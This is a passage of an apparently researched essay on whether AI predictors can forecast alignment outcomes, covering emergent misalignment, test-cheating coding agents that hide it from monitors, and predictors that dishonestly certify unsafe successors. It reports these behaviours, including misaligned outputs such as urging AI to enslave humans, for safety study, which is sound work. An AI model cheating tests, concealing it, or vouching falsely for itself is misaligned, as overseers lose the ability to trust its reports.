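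Some critics of Scientist AI point out that a truthful answer can still lead to a dangerous agent. If asked which plan is most likely to cure a particular cancer, the system might truthfully give the highest probability to building an agent to do the research. The guardrail might block this plan, but only if the designers' definition of harm covered what such an agent might do.

Critics also doubt that a system trained on a fixed body of data can learn what causes what. Suppose records show that agents trained with a certain kind of oversight have fewer accidents. The oversight may prevent accidents, or careful laboratories may be more likely to use it. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but an experiment that assigned the oversight at random would.

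The objection is too strong as a general claim, because LawZero's data would include results from experiments that others have run, and the order of events rules out many causal explanations. Where two theories still fit equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say the system would average over both and have no drive to find out which is right. The researchers would then get a middling probability, which reflects the uncertainty but is of little use until they run the experiment themselves.

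## Which alignment questions a predictor could answer

If a predictor gives a middling probability to an explanation of why an agent cheats, a laboratory can run an experiment to test it. Many other alignment questions can't be tested this way because they concern systems nobody has built, depend on what a word means, or are about what people ought to do. How much a predictor can help depends on what would make an answer true, so the table sorts questions on that basis.

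| Kind of question | Example query | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | "This monitoring program stops on every input." | Proofs and counterexamples |
| Experimental | "A plain ban on tailoring programs to the tests will at least halve this agent's rate of cheating." | Results of similar experiments, then the experiment itself |
| Forecast about a system not yet built | "An agent trained with this recipe on ten times the computing power will hide its cheating from its monitor." | Results from weaker agents, trends, and theories of why agents cheat |
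| Conceptual | "An agent that reports passing every test, but omits that it wrote its program to fit them, is deceiving its user." | How people use the word, and arguments about which cases belong together |
| Normative | "The laboratory ought not to release an agent that carries a 1 per cent risk of serious harm." | Moral arguments, though philosophers dispute whether these are evidence of anything |

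Mathematical claims are the simplest case. If the data and the axioms settle a claim, its Bayesian posterior is 0 or 1. A predictor with limited computing power may not find the proof, and Bengio and colleagues don't assume that theirs will. The predictor might give a conjecture a probability of 0.8, and the Explainer could propose a proof outline that justifies more confidence. Once somebody writes the proof out in full, a program can check it, so nobody has to trust the predictor. But mathematics alone settles few alignment questions. LawZero's safety theorem, for example, doesn't establish how rare dangerous Predictors are.

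### Predicting the results of experiments

A predictor's record is easiest to check on experimental questions, and researchers have tested ordinary language models on these. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a chatbot, and asked which had done better on the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. It chose correctly on 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without the training did little or no better than guessing. On 45 pairs from language research, which included alignment topics, the trained system got 64.4 per cent right and a majority vote of five experts got 48.9 per cent.

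The fairest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. The system got 21 right (63.6 per cent), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time. In a successor study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past comparisons matched or beat the leading general models. That study covers only language research and doesn't establish how much the predictions would help someone choose which ideas to pursue.

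Picking the better idea is easier than estimating how much difference it will make. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five leading models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes, but its predictions had an R² of only 0.49 against the actual results. Its accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

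Predictions of this quality can help a laboratory decide what to try first. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would yield about 70 per cent of the gain from the best idea on the list. But all five models underestimated large changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. If a predictor did the same with alignment experiments, it would underestimate the effect of the rare training change that makes an agent much more likely to cheat.

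Past results seem to improve predictions more than a better model or longer reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings and had Claude Opus 5 predict the effects of changes it had not seen. They scored how well its ranking of the changes matched the true ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.51 without earlier results and 0.77 with results from the same setting. In a separate test, results from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. Among 13 models compared in one setting, the weakest with past results beat the strongest without them.

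A laboratory with a long log of experiments on similar agents could therefore expect fairly good predictions. Old results can be misleading for a new kind of agent. Wang and colleagues describe a change to the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training) that had helped in most earlier settings. A simple statistical method predicted from those results that the change would improve a model that already used the same type of optimizer. It made that model worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without seeing any past results.

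In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 11 language models the first fifth of real training runs, along with their settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. A perfect forecast scored 1, and a forecast that repeated the last value scored 0. On smooth loss curves, the best models scored 0.66 and a curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program 0.13. But neither the language models nor any other method could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail. This is the most worrying result for safety, because alignment researchers mostly want warning of such exceptions.

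Hubinger and colleagues propose asking a predictor for research that people have not yet written, which requires a different skill. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark built on about 100,000 AI papers, comes close to testing it. Models had to write the title and abstract of a research team's next paper, given the team's members and the papers they would build on. GPT-5 did best, and its abstracts averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones. Ai2 also simulated a year of research, adding each month's generated papers to the literature that the next month's papers would build on. The generated papers became more and more alike and covered a narrower range of ideas than real researchers' papers did. Newer models may do better, but predicting the alignment research of 2050 would involve many such years.

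### Forecasts about systems nobody has built

Nobody can yet run the experiment that would settle a question about a future agent, so a laboratory has to rely partly on the predictor's general record as a forecaster. AI systems now have a very good record on ordinary questions about world events. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than nine times in ten. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

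Other comparisons are more open to dispute. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also noted that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had followed the market prices it was given almost exactly. The institute accepts that its human baseline is becoming outdated and planned a new round for the autumn. The Metaculus contest avoids that problem because both teams forecast in the same season.

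These contests mostly involve short-range questions that somebody can settle. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why skill at them may not carry over to a laboratory's questions about a future agent. The laboratory wants to know what will happen *if* it uses a certain training recipe. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before that article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The laboratory also wants to know what the recipe would cause, which can differ from what usually happens when laboratories choose it. To measure skill at causal questions, the institute is using a strategy game that it can replay from the same position with one thing changed. Alignment researchers could do something similar by training small agents twice and changing only the recipe.

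People and AI systems have also both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, asking a model to assume fast progress doesn't solve this, because the model raises all its estimates about AI without working out the implications. A predictor that underestimates what a future agent can do would probably also underestimate the harm that agent could cause. For questions several years ahead, there are hardly any settled AI forecasts to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether good calibration on well-specified questions would extend to vaguer, long-range ones. Forecasting the goals of one particular agent is likely to be harder still.

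### What counts as deception

Suppose the coding agent correctly reports that its program passes every test, but doesn't mention that it wrote the program to recognise the tests. The agent has probably deceived someone if deception means acting in order to give someone a false belief, but not if it means asserting something one believes to be false. Even a predictor with every fact about the agent could not settle whether it was deceptive, because that depends on which definition is used.

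This causes a practical problem if the laboratory asks for the probability that the agent is deceptive without defining the word. An answer of 0.6 could mean that the evidence about the agent is mixed, or that the evidence is clear and the predictor gives a 0.6 probability to the broader definition being the intended one. More tests of the agent would help only in the first case. LawZero assumes that a single shared meaning is the simplest explanation of how people use a term, but "deception" may well have several meanings.

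A predictor can help with conceptual questions once people have turned them into empirical ones. Given two definitions of deception, for example, it could estimate the probability that an agent meets each one, or what proportion of alignment researchers would call the agent's behaviour deceptive. It could also estimate which definition better identifies agents that go on to cause harm, and a laboratory would have good reason to prefer that definition. People would still have to decide whether they want the concept for predicting harm.

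### Moral claims

LawZero handles moral remarks in the same way as other contested claims. Its training data records as fact that A said "torture is wrong", but not that torture is wrong, because people who disagree about morality can still agree on whether A said it. Bengio and colleagues say this avoids controversial philosophical commitments. They add that if moral claims have definite truth values, Scientist AI, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to converge on the moral truth. Their argument for accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

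The philosophical dispute affects what the predictor's answer to a moral question would mean. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral remark expresses an attitude such as disapproval, and so is neither true nor false. On this view, "Torture is wrong" resembles "Red is the best color", which LawZero treats as an expression of the speaker's preference. The predictor could estimate how many people disapprove of torture, but there would be no further fact about whether torture is wrong.

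Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, "torture is wrong" is a latent variable, like the claim that a retrained agent no longer cheats. The predictor would give it a probability, but the data might never change that probability. Suppose the prior is 0.5, and people would condemn torture with probability 0.9 whether or not it is really wrong, because sympathy and upbringing are enough to explain the condemnation. The posterior is then

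(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5,

and a million similar remarks would leave it there. A realist could reply that people sometimes recognise a wrong by thinking about it, so the moral truth does affect what they say. In that case the remarks would count as evidence, but how strongly would depend on how reliable moral reflection is, and people disagree about that too.

The design isn't completely neutral between these views. The Explainer has to propose that a remark is true only in cases where the remark makes a claim, so whoever builds the conversion process must decide whether "torture is wrong" makes one. If they decide it does, they side with the realists on this point, and if not, with the non-cognitivists.

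A laboratory can avoid much of this by asking whether an action would violate a stated moral principle. LawZero expects the predictor to be able to estimate this without caring about the principle itself. For example, evidence can settle whether a plan would reveal a patient's records without consent. People still have to choose the principle, unless they ask the predictor to infer what humans want, which replaces the moral question with one about human intentions.

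### The choice inside "Is this agent safe?"

Some questions that look empirical also depend on a value judgment. If the laboratory asks the predictor whether its coding agent is safe to release for a year, the question must specify which outcomes count as harm and how much risk is too much. The table uses invented estimates to show how the answer depends on both.

| Outcome that counts as harm | Estimated probability | Verdict if the limit is 5% | Verdict if the limit is 1% | Verdict if the limit is 0.1% |
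|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a customer's data | 4% | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The agent causes a loss of more than $1 million | 0.4% | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

The evidence and the predictor's honesty are the same throughout, so people who accept both estimates could still disagree about releasing the agent. Better data would make the 4 per cent and 0.4 per cent estimates more reliable but would not determine which row or column to use.

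Bengio and colleagues leave these choices to people. Their safety theorem bounds the probability of exceeding a limit on total risk, but people must first describe the harm and choose the limit. Bengio's view that even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe is unacceptable is one such choice. A company that expects large profits from an agent might choose a higher limit, although much of the harm could fall on people outside it.

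If the laboratory asked for the probability that "this agent is safe" without defining "safe", the predictor would have to infer a meaning from how people use the word, and its answer would depend on definitions and limits that nobody had stated. If the laboratory published its definition of harm and its limit along with the estimate, the people who bear the risk could dispute them.

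## Predicting an agent's goals and behaviour before it is trained

Once a laboratory has defined harm and set a limit, it still needs an estimate of the risk. For a candidate agent, a proposed agent that exists only as a training recipe, the predictor has to forecast something nobody can yet observe. Such a forecast can have four targets, each harder than the one before:

1. A score on a known test, such as the share of a fixed set of coding problems the agent will solve.
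2. The change in a trait that given training data will cause, such as whether 1,000 new examples will make the agent flatter users more.
3. Behaviour in new situations, such as what the agent will do when it runs unattended for a week in a customer's system.
4. The goal the agent will learn.

People can check the first two by training the agent and testing it, and the third by waiting for the situation to arise. They can't check the fourth so directly, because many goals fit the same behaviour. Suppose the laboratory retrains its cheating coding agent with clearer instructions. Throughout training, the tests are correct and match the instructions, and a reviewer approves every program that passes. An agent that wants to help the user would write the same programs as one that wants to pass tests or please the reviewer. Even a complete record of training wouldn't show which of these agents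 the recipe had produced.

Two runs of the same recipe may also produce different agents because of details such as the order of the examples. The predictor should therefore return a distribution over the goals a recipe might produce. A single probability doesn't show whether the uncertainty is about the recipe or comes from chance differences between runs. Suppose the predictor gives a 0.3 probability that the next run will produce a test-seeking agent. It might assign 0.3 to the recipe always producing such an agent and 0.7 to it never doing so, or it might give each run an independent 30 per cent chance. If the laboratory trains one agent and somehow establishes that it is not test-seeking, the probability for the next run falls to zero in the first case and stays at 0.3 in the second. The laboratory therefore needs to know which case applies before it can rely on a pilot run.

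### Forecasting known tests

Most good forecasts of test scores depend on a training run that has already started. In the study of training curves by Zhao and colleagues, giving language models more information about such a run did not always improve their forecasts. When Claude Opus 5 saw the settings as well as the curve, its skill on fine-tuning runs fell by 0.19. Most of the loss came from runs that went over the same data several times. When Opus 5 knew that a run repeated its data, it typically predicted 2.7 times the improvement that followed, and 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. Models do memorise repeated data, but the effect was much weaker here than Opus 5 assumed. GPT-5.6 Sol improved slightly with the same information. A predictor with a plausible theory of how agents acquire goals could make a similar mistake, and before training it would have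 no curve to correct it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast something closer to safety: how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tested. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it elicits a bad answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the risk lies mainly in the few worst queries. As the number of queries grows, the worst one gets worse in a regular way. Suppose that the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour with probability 10⁻³, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻². Multiplying the number of queries by ten has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about −1.33 for 10,000 queries and −0.89 for 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 should elicit the behaviour about 13 per cent of the time. (The starting figures are invented.)

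Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 queries to forecast misuse over 90,000 queries, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under many different system prompts. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had led the model to choose such an answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

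This method predicts behaviour before release, which is useful, but not before training, because it needs a finished model to query. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that assumption fails.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues published this field's best-known unforeseen result, which they had found by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts.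 It recommended that AIs enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. This suggests that experts did not foresee the effect, although a rating of surprise is a looser measure than a probability given in advance. In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley attributes the discovery largely to luck. OpenAI's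 automatic check had rejected his training file, so he removed the most suspicious examples until the file passed. A slightly stricter check would have left him with a smaller file, and the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples, so he thinks his team would probably have missed it.

A forecaster would have had to account for both the intentions implied by the training data and the size of the model. In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed aligned, as did models trained on the same insecure answers when the users in the data had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The assistant's answers were identical in the two insecure-code datasets, so what the model learned depended on what those answers implied about the assistant's intentions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, so a laboratory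 that tried the same training on the smaller model first would have been falsely reassured.

Later work suggested explanations for the effect. Researchers at OpenAI suggested that pretraining teaches a model many personas and that bad examples amplify a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit the 6,000 examples, so this would be evidence about which rule training tends to favour. A predictor needs this kind of evidence for the fourth target, but here it came from training the models and observing the results.

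Some of the variation may not be worth forecasting. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences also produced misaligned answers, at a rate of 5.9 per cent, about as high as some studies found after training on malicious code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length explained most of the effect when a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. A forecast of "misalignment" is therefore hard to score unless it specifies the behaviour, the questions and the judge.

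### Forecasting from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to forecast such effects before training. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless training does. The paper tests its forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets the forecasters had not seen, to imitate predicting a stronger model's behaviour from that of weaker ones.

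The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45, so they could not usefully predict how training would change them.

Chen, Lee and colleagues did better, scoring 0.80, by splitting up the task. One model searches the dataset for corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly these push towards each failure. A simple statistical formula then combines the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure has appeared in past runs, and how prone the model was to it before training. The formula relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure, which measures how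 strongly the data push in some bad direction. Because this uses the main lesson of emergent misalignment, the system's success doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted emergent misalignment before it was discovered.

The probabilities were only moderately informative. The failure appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so a forecaster that always answered 0.22 would have a Brier score of about 0.17, compared with the system's 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the system when given the same four signals, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 0.22. For a guardrail that compares a probability with a limit, this difference in calibration matters more than the ranking.

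The study covers only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples and measures failures with multiple-choice questions. Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data. This often reduced misalignment on their own questions, but in simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to imitate the effect of training without training the model. They average the model's internal activations over the new data, add the result to its activations while it answers test questions, and see how its answers change. In their main test, the training data could shift a model's favourite animal, place or leader without visibly referring to it. Keyword searches and GPT-4o detected nothing in these data. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each target.

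| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth predicts a rise where the rate fell sharply. Wang, Xu and colleagues also selected the best result from a range of strengths for the added signal, which a laboratory might be unable to do before it knew the answer. The method takes about a fifth as much computation as fine-tuning, so it may still be useful as a warning, but it could not support a claim that a dataset is safe.

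A related idea, the persona vector, is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Researchers find it by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that lack it. The 2025 paper that introduced the technique proposed using it to flag training data that would change a model's character. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested persona vectors and other methods on a harder problem, predicting how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values drawn from Anthropic's published principles for its models, and measured the effect on 66 values. They then checked whether values that had similar representations in the model before fine-tuning also changed together afterwards.

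The best methods used activations, as persona vectors do, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects of training. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so a value's description is almost no help in predicting how training on it will affect the others. Methods based on similarity could not have scored above about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions but the effects of training can differ with the direction. These results are evidence that some effects can be predicted before training, but a laboratory that relied on such predictions would often be wrong about individual values.

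Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a trained model to misbehave, so that developers can remove them and train again. It can explain a failure and help prevent the next one, but only after someone has trained a misaligned model. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest using attribution for forecasting, by ranking individual examples according to how much they contribute to a predicted failure. They have not yet tried this.

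### From one domain to another

The third target, behaviour in new situations, needs a rule for how a trait learned in one place carries over to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly simple one. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in others, such as cooking or home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a single line:

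Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on repairs about 31 per cent of the time. At 84 per cent in medicine, the figure for repairs would be about 54 per cent. (These values of α and β are invented.)

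The same line worked for models of different sizes and from different developers, which is encouraging for predicting a new model's behaviour from older ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one model and then predicted that model's results, the median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope for one pair of domains was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

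Predicting from the line requires the rate in the training domain, which a laboratory can get only by training the model and measuring it. The method therefore predicts the third target only after training. Combined with a forecast of the training-domain rate, it could give a prediction before training, but the errors of the two steps would add up. Designers can also use the study's finding that restricting training to a model's last few layers flattened the slope for unsafe advice, so the model could learn the behaviour in one domain and carry less of it into others.

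Reading the training examples cannot replace such a rule. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned only from examples that were appropriate in their own context, then applied the same behaviour where it was wrong. On questions of gender equality, their rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29–51 per cent. A reviewer could have correctly approved every example and still misjudged how the model would behave.

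### Agents beyond the data

All of this work studied models that were already familiar technology. In the study by Chen, Lee and colleagues, the test models were weaker than the models making the forecasts. But the alignment plan needs forecasts about an agent more capable than any in the predictor's data. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the hazards of such an agent.

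A well-calibrated predictor should be unsure here, and some invented numbers show how that affects a guardrail. Suppose 20 earlier agents all proved safe. A standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(20 + 2), or about 4.5 per cent. After 98 safe agents it would be 1 per cent. But the rule treats the next agent as one more of the same kind. Say the predictor gives a 0.1 probability that the new agent is capable enough for the old record not to apply, and that in this case the chance of danger is 0.5. The estimate is then at least

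0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05,

however many weaker agents have behaved well. If the laboratory's limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail refuses the design. It will also refuse every other design at that level of capability, because nothing in the calculation depends on the design.

Such a guardrail could be honest and perfectly calibrated. If five in every hundred agents of this kind would be dangerous, 0.05 is the correct average, and people who obey the guardrail avoid all five. They also lose the 95 safe ones. Obeying it amounts to a halt, which may be wise, but it doesn't help a laboratory learn which design is safer. A laboratory that has every proposal refused may also stop consulting the predictor.

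Raising the limit doesn't solve this, since a limit of 6 per cent would let through all the designs, including the dangerous ones. The predictor is useful only if it has grounds for giving some designs a probability of 0.1 per cent and others 20 per cent. Regularities that hold across many models could supply such grounds. For example, if training only the last layers has limited the spread of bad behaviour in every model so far, a predictor has some reason to expect the same in the next one. Liu and colleagues found a hint of a similar regularity, in that their maps of which values resemble each other were very similar across different base models, with an average correlation of 0.84. But it is unclear whether these regularities would survive a large jump in capability.

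A laboratory could take smaller steps. If a slightly more capable agent has only a 0.01 probability of falling outside the old record, the estimated risk drops to 0.005, which is within the 1 per cent limit. But ten such steps carry a combined risk of about 4.9 per cent, almost the same as one large step. Smaller steps therefore help only if people learn from examining each agent before building the next, and stop when something looks wrong. The size of a step is also hard to judge. For example, someone who had trained only GPT-4o mini on insecure code would not have guessed what the same training did to GPT-4o.

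### What success would look like

In a convincing test, researchers would record forecasts before training starts, for models more capable than any in the predictor's data. They would run each training recipe several times to check the predicted spread as well as the average. The forecasts should cover open-ended behaviour, including kinds of failure that were not on the predictor's list. They should also be more accurate than two simple baselines: the past frequency of the failure and the result of the same recipe on the next weaker model.

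Emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave broadly, would be a good test case. Researchers could train a predictor only on records from before February 2025, when the effect was reported, and ask it how likely broad misbehaviour is after each of four finetuning runs: GPT-4o on insecure code, GPT-4o on secure code, GPT-4o on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and GPT-4o mini on insecure code. A high probability for the first run and low probabilities for the others would be impressive, whereas high probabilities for all four would show only that the predictor was cautious.

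Researchers could then widen the capability gap between the models the predictor knows and those it forecasts, and see whether accuracy falls. An early sign that it need not comes from the study by Chen, Lee and colleagues, where the AUROC stayed near 0.80 whether they held out the most capable models or a random selection. However, the gap ran only from small models to ones like GPT-4.1. Researchers would also need many trials before they could trust very low estimates, just as they would to confirm that dangerous Predictors are rare.

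The closest researchers can come to testing a forecast about an agent's goals is to see what the agent does when two possible goals conflict. The predictor forecasts whether the retrained coding agent will do what the user wants or try to pass the tests when the two disagree. The researchers then give the agent faulty tests and a user who has clearly described something else. Correct forecasts across many such conflicts would be good evidence that the predictor can tell which goals a training recipe produces. This evidence would be weaker for a very capable agent, which might recognise that the conflict was staged and behave well for that reason.

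## When the predictor vouches for itself or for its successors

Suppose a predictor forecasts all those conflicts correctly and then approves the retrained coding agent. Its approval is a certificate, a statement by a person or an AI that a given system is safe enough to use. A certificate helps only if the laboratory already has some reason to trust its issuer. In three situations that reason seems to come from the predictor itself:

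- In self-report, the laboratory asks the predictor whether it is honest.
- In self-screening, the guardrail uses the predictor to judge whether the predictor's own answers are safe to release.
- In succession, the predictor certifies an agent, which later certifies another agent.

### What a certificate is worth

Say the laboratory thinks the agent is as likely to be safe as not, and is 90 per cent sure that the predictor is honest. Assume also that an honest predictor never makes a mistake, and that a dishonest one answers "safe" whatever the truth. If the agent is safe, the answer is certain to be "safe". If the agent is dangerous, the answer is "safe" only when the predictor is dishonest, which has a probability of 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

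odds after = odds before × 1 / (1 − trust) = 1 × 1 / 0.1 = 10.

Odds of ten to one correspond to a probability of about 91 per cent. Asking the same predictor again can't raise that figure, because the remaining 9 per cent covers only cases where the predictor is dishonest. If an honest predictor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the figure drops to about 87 per cent.

The table gives the laboratory's confidence in the agent after a "safe" from a predictor that is perfect when honest.

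| Trust in the predictor | Agent had a 50% chance of being safe | Agent had a 10% chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

If the laboratory starts at even odds that the agent is safe, its remaining doubt about the agent is roughly its doubt about the predictor. A laboratory that accepts at most a 1 per cent risk therefore needs to be about 99 per cent sure of the predictor before asking it about the agent. If the laboratory starts out suspicious of the agent, it needs to be even surer of the predictor.

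On these assumptions, a refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval. A dishonest predictor never answers "unsafe", so that answer must be honest and correct. (The assumptions exclude a predictor that tries to block safe agents.) A run of approvals is evidence that the predictor is dishonest. Suppose it approves four agents in a row, each of which independently had an even chance of being safe. An honest predictor would do this only one time in 16, and a dishonest one would do it every time. The laboratory's confidence that the predictor is honest should fall from 90 to 36 per cent, and its confidence that any one of the four agents is safe should be only 68 per cent.

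### Asking the predictor about itself

Asking a predictor whether it is honest provides no evidence, because an honest predictor and a dishonest one will both say yes. A laboratory that was 90 per cent confident in the predictor's honesty before asking should still be 90 per cent confident afterwards.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes a visitor to an island of knights, who always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. If the three types are equally common, the probability that he is a knight rises from 33 to 40 per cent, because half the fools would have said no. But the probability that he is a knave rises by the same amount. Similarly, questioning a predictor about itself can expose one whose answers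 are muddled, but it can't distinguish an honest predictor from a consistently dishonest one.

Philosophers have studied a less obvious version of the same mistake, called bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000, and Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Each day she reads the gauge, believes it, and notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank. After many days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. She has never looked in the tank, so she has only compared the gauge with itself.

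Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this "problem of easy knowledge" affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. James Van Cleve has argued that the obvious remedy, requiring evidence of reliability first, leads to scepticism, since people would need a reliable source for that evidence too. *Easy knowledge*, a reply to Cohen, defends the view that some knowledge doesn't require such evidence first, while Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, argues that recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge are unsatisfactory.

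Titelbaum suggests testing whether an investigation is "no-lose", meaning that the investigator knows beforehand that it can't count against a claim but will support the claim if it's true. He argues that, with a few exceptions such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows such investigations. In one of his examples, a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell stories of his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if he is a ladies' man and invent convincing ones if he isn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he learns nothing from them about whether the jester is a ladies' man.

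A laboratory could make Roxanne's mistake without noticing if it used the predictor to write the answer key for a test of honesty and then marked the predictor against that key. The score would be perfect but worthless as evidence of honesty. Something similar has already happened with ordinary models in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, where Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases of cheating by agents that were also running Claude Opus 4.8.

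The parallel with Roxanne is imperfect, because the philosophers' puzzle concerns someone who has no view about the source. A laboratory that reasons with probabilities has to start with some level of trust, and Bayes' rule then blocks the bootstrapping. A gauge agrees with itself whether or not it is reliable, so the agreement should not change the laboratory's trust. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether that trust should start at 90 per cent or at 50. Barnett argues that relying on a questionable source about its own reliability is a mistake only because relying on it about anything is a mistake. On this view, a laboratory that would dismiss the predictor's answer about itself should be just as wary of the predictor's answer about the agent.

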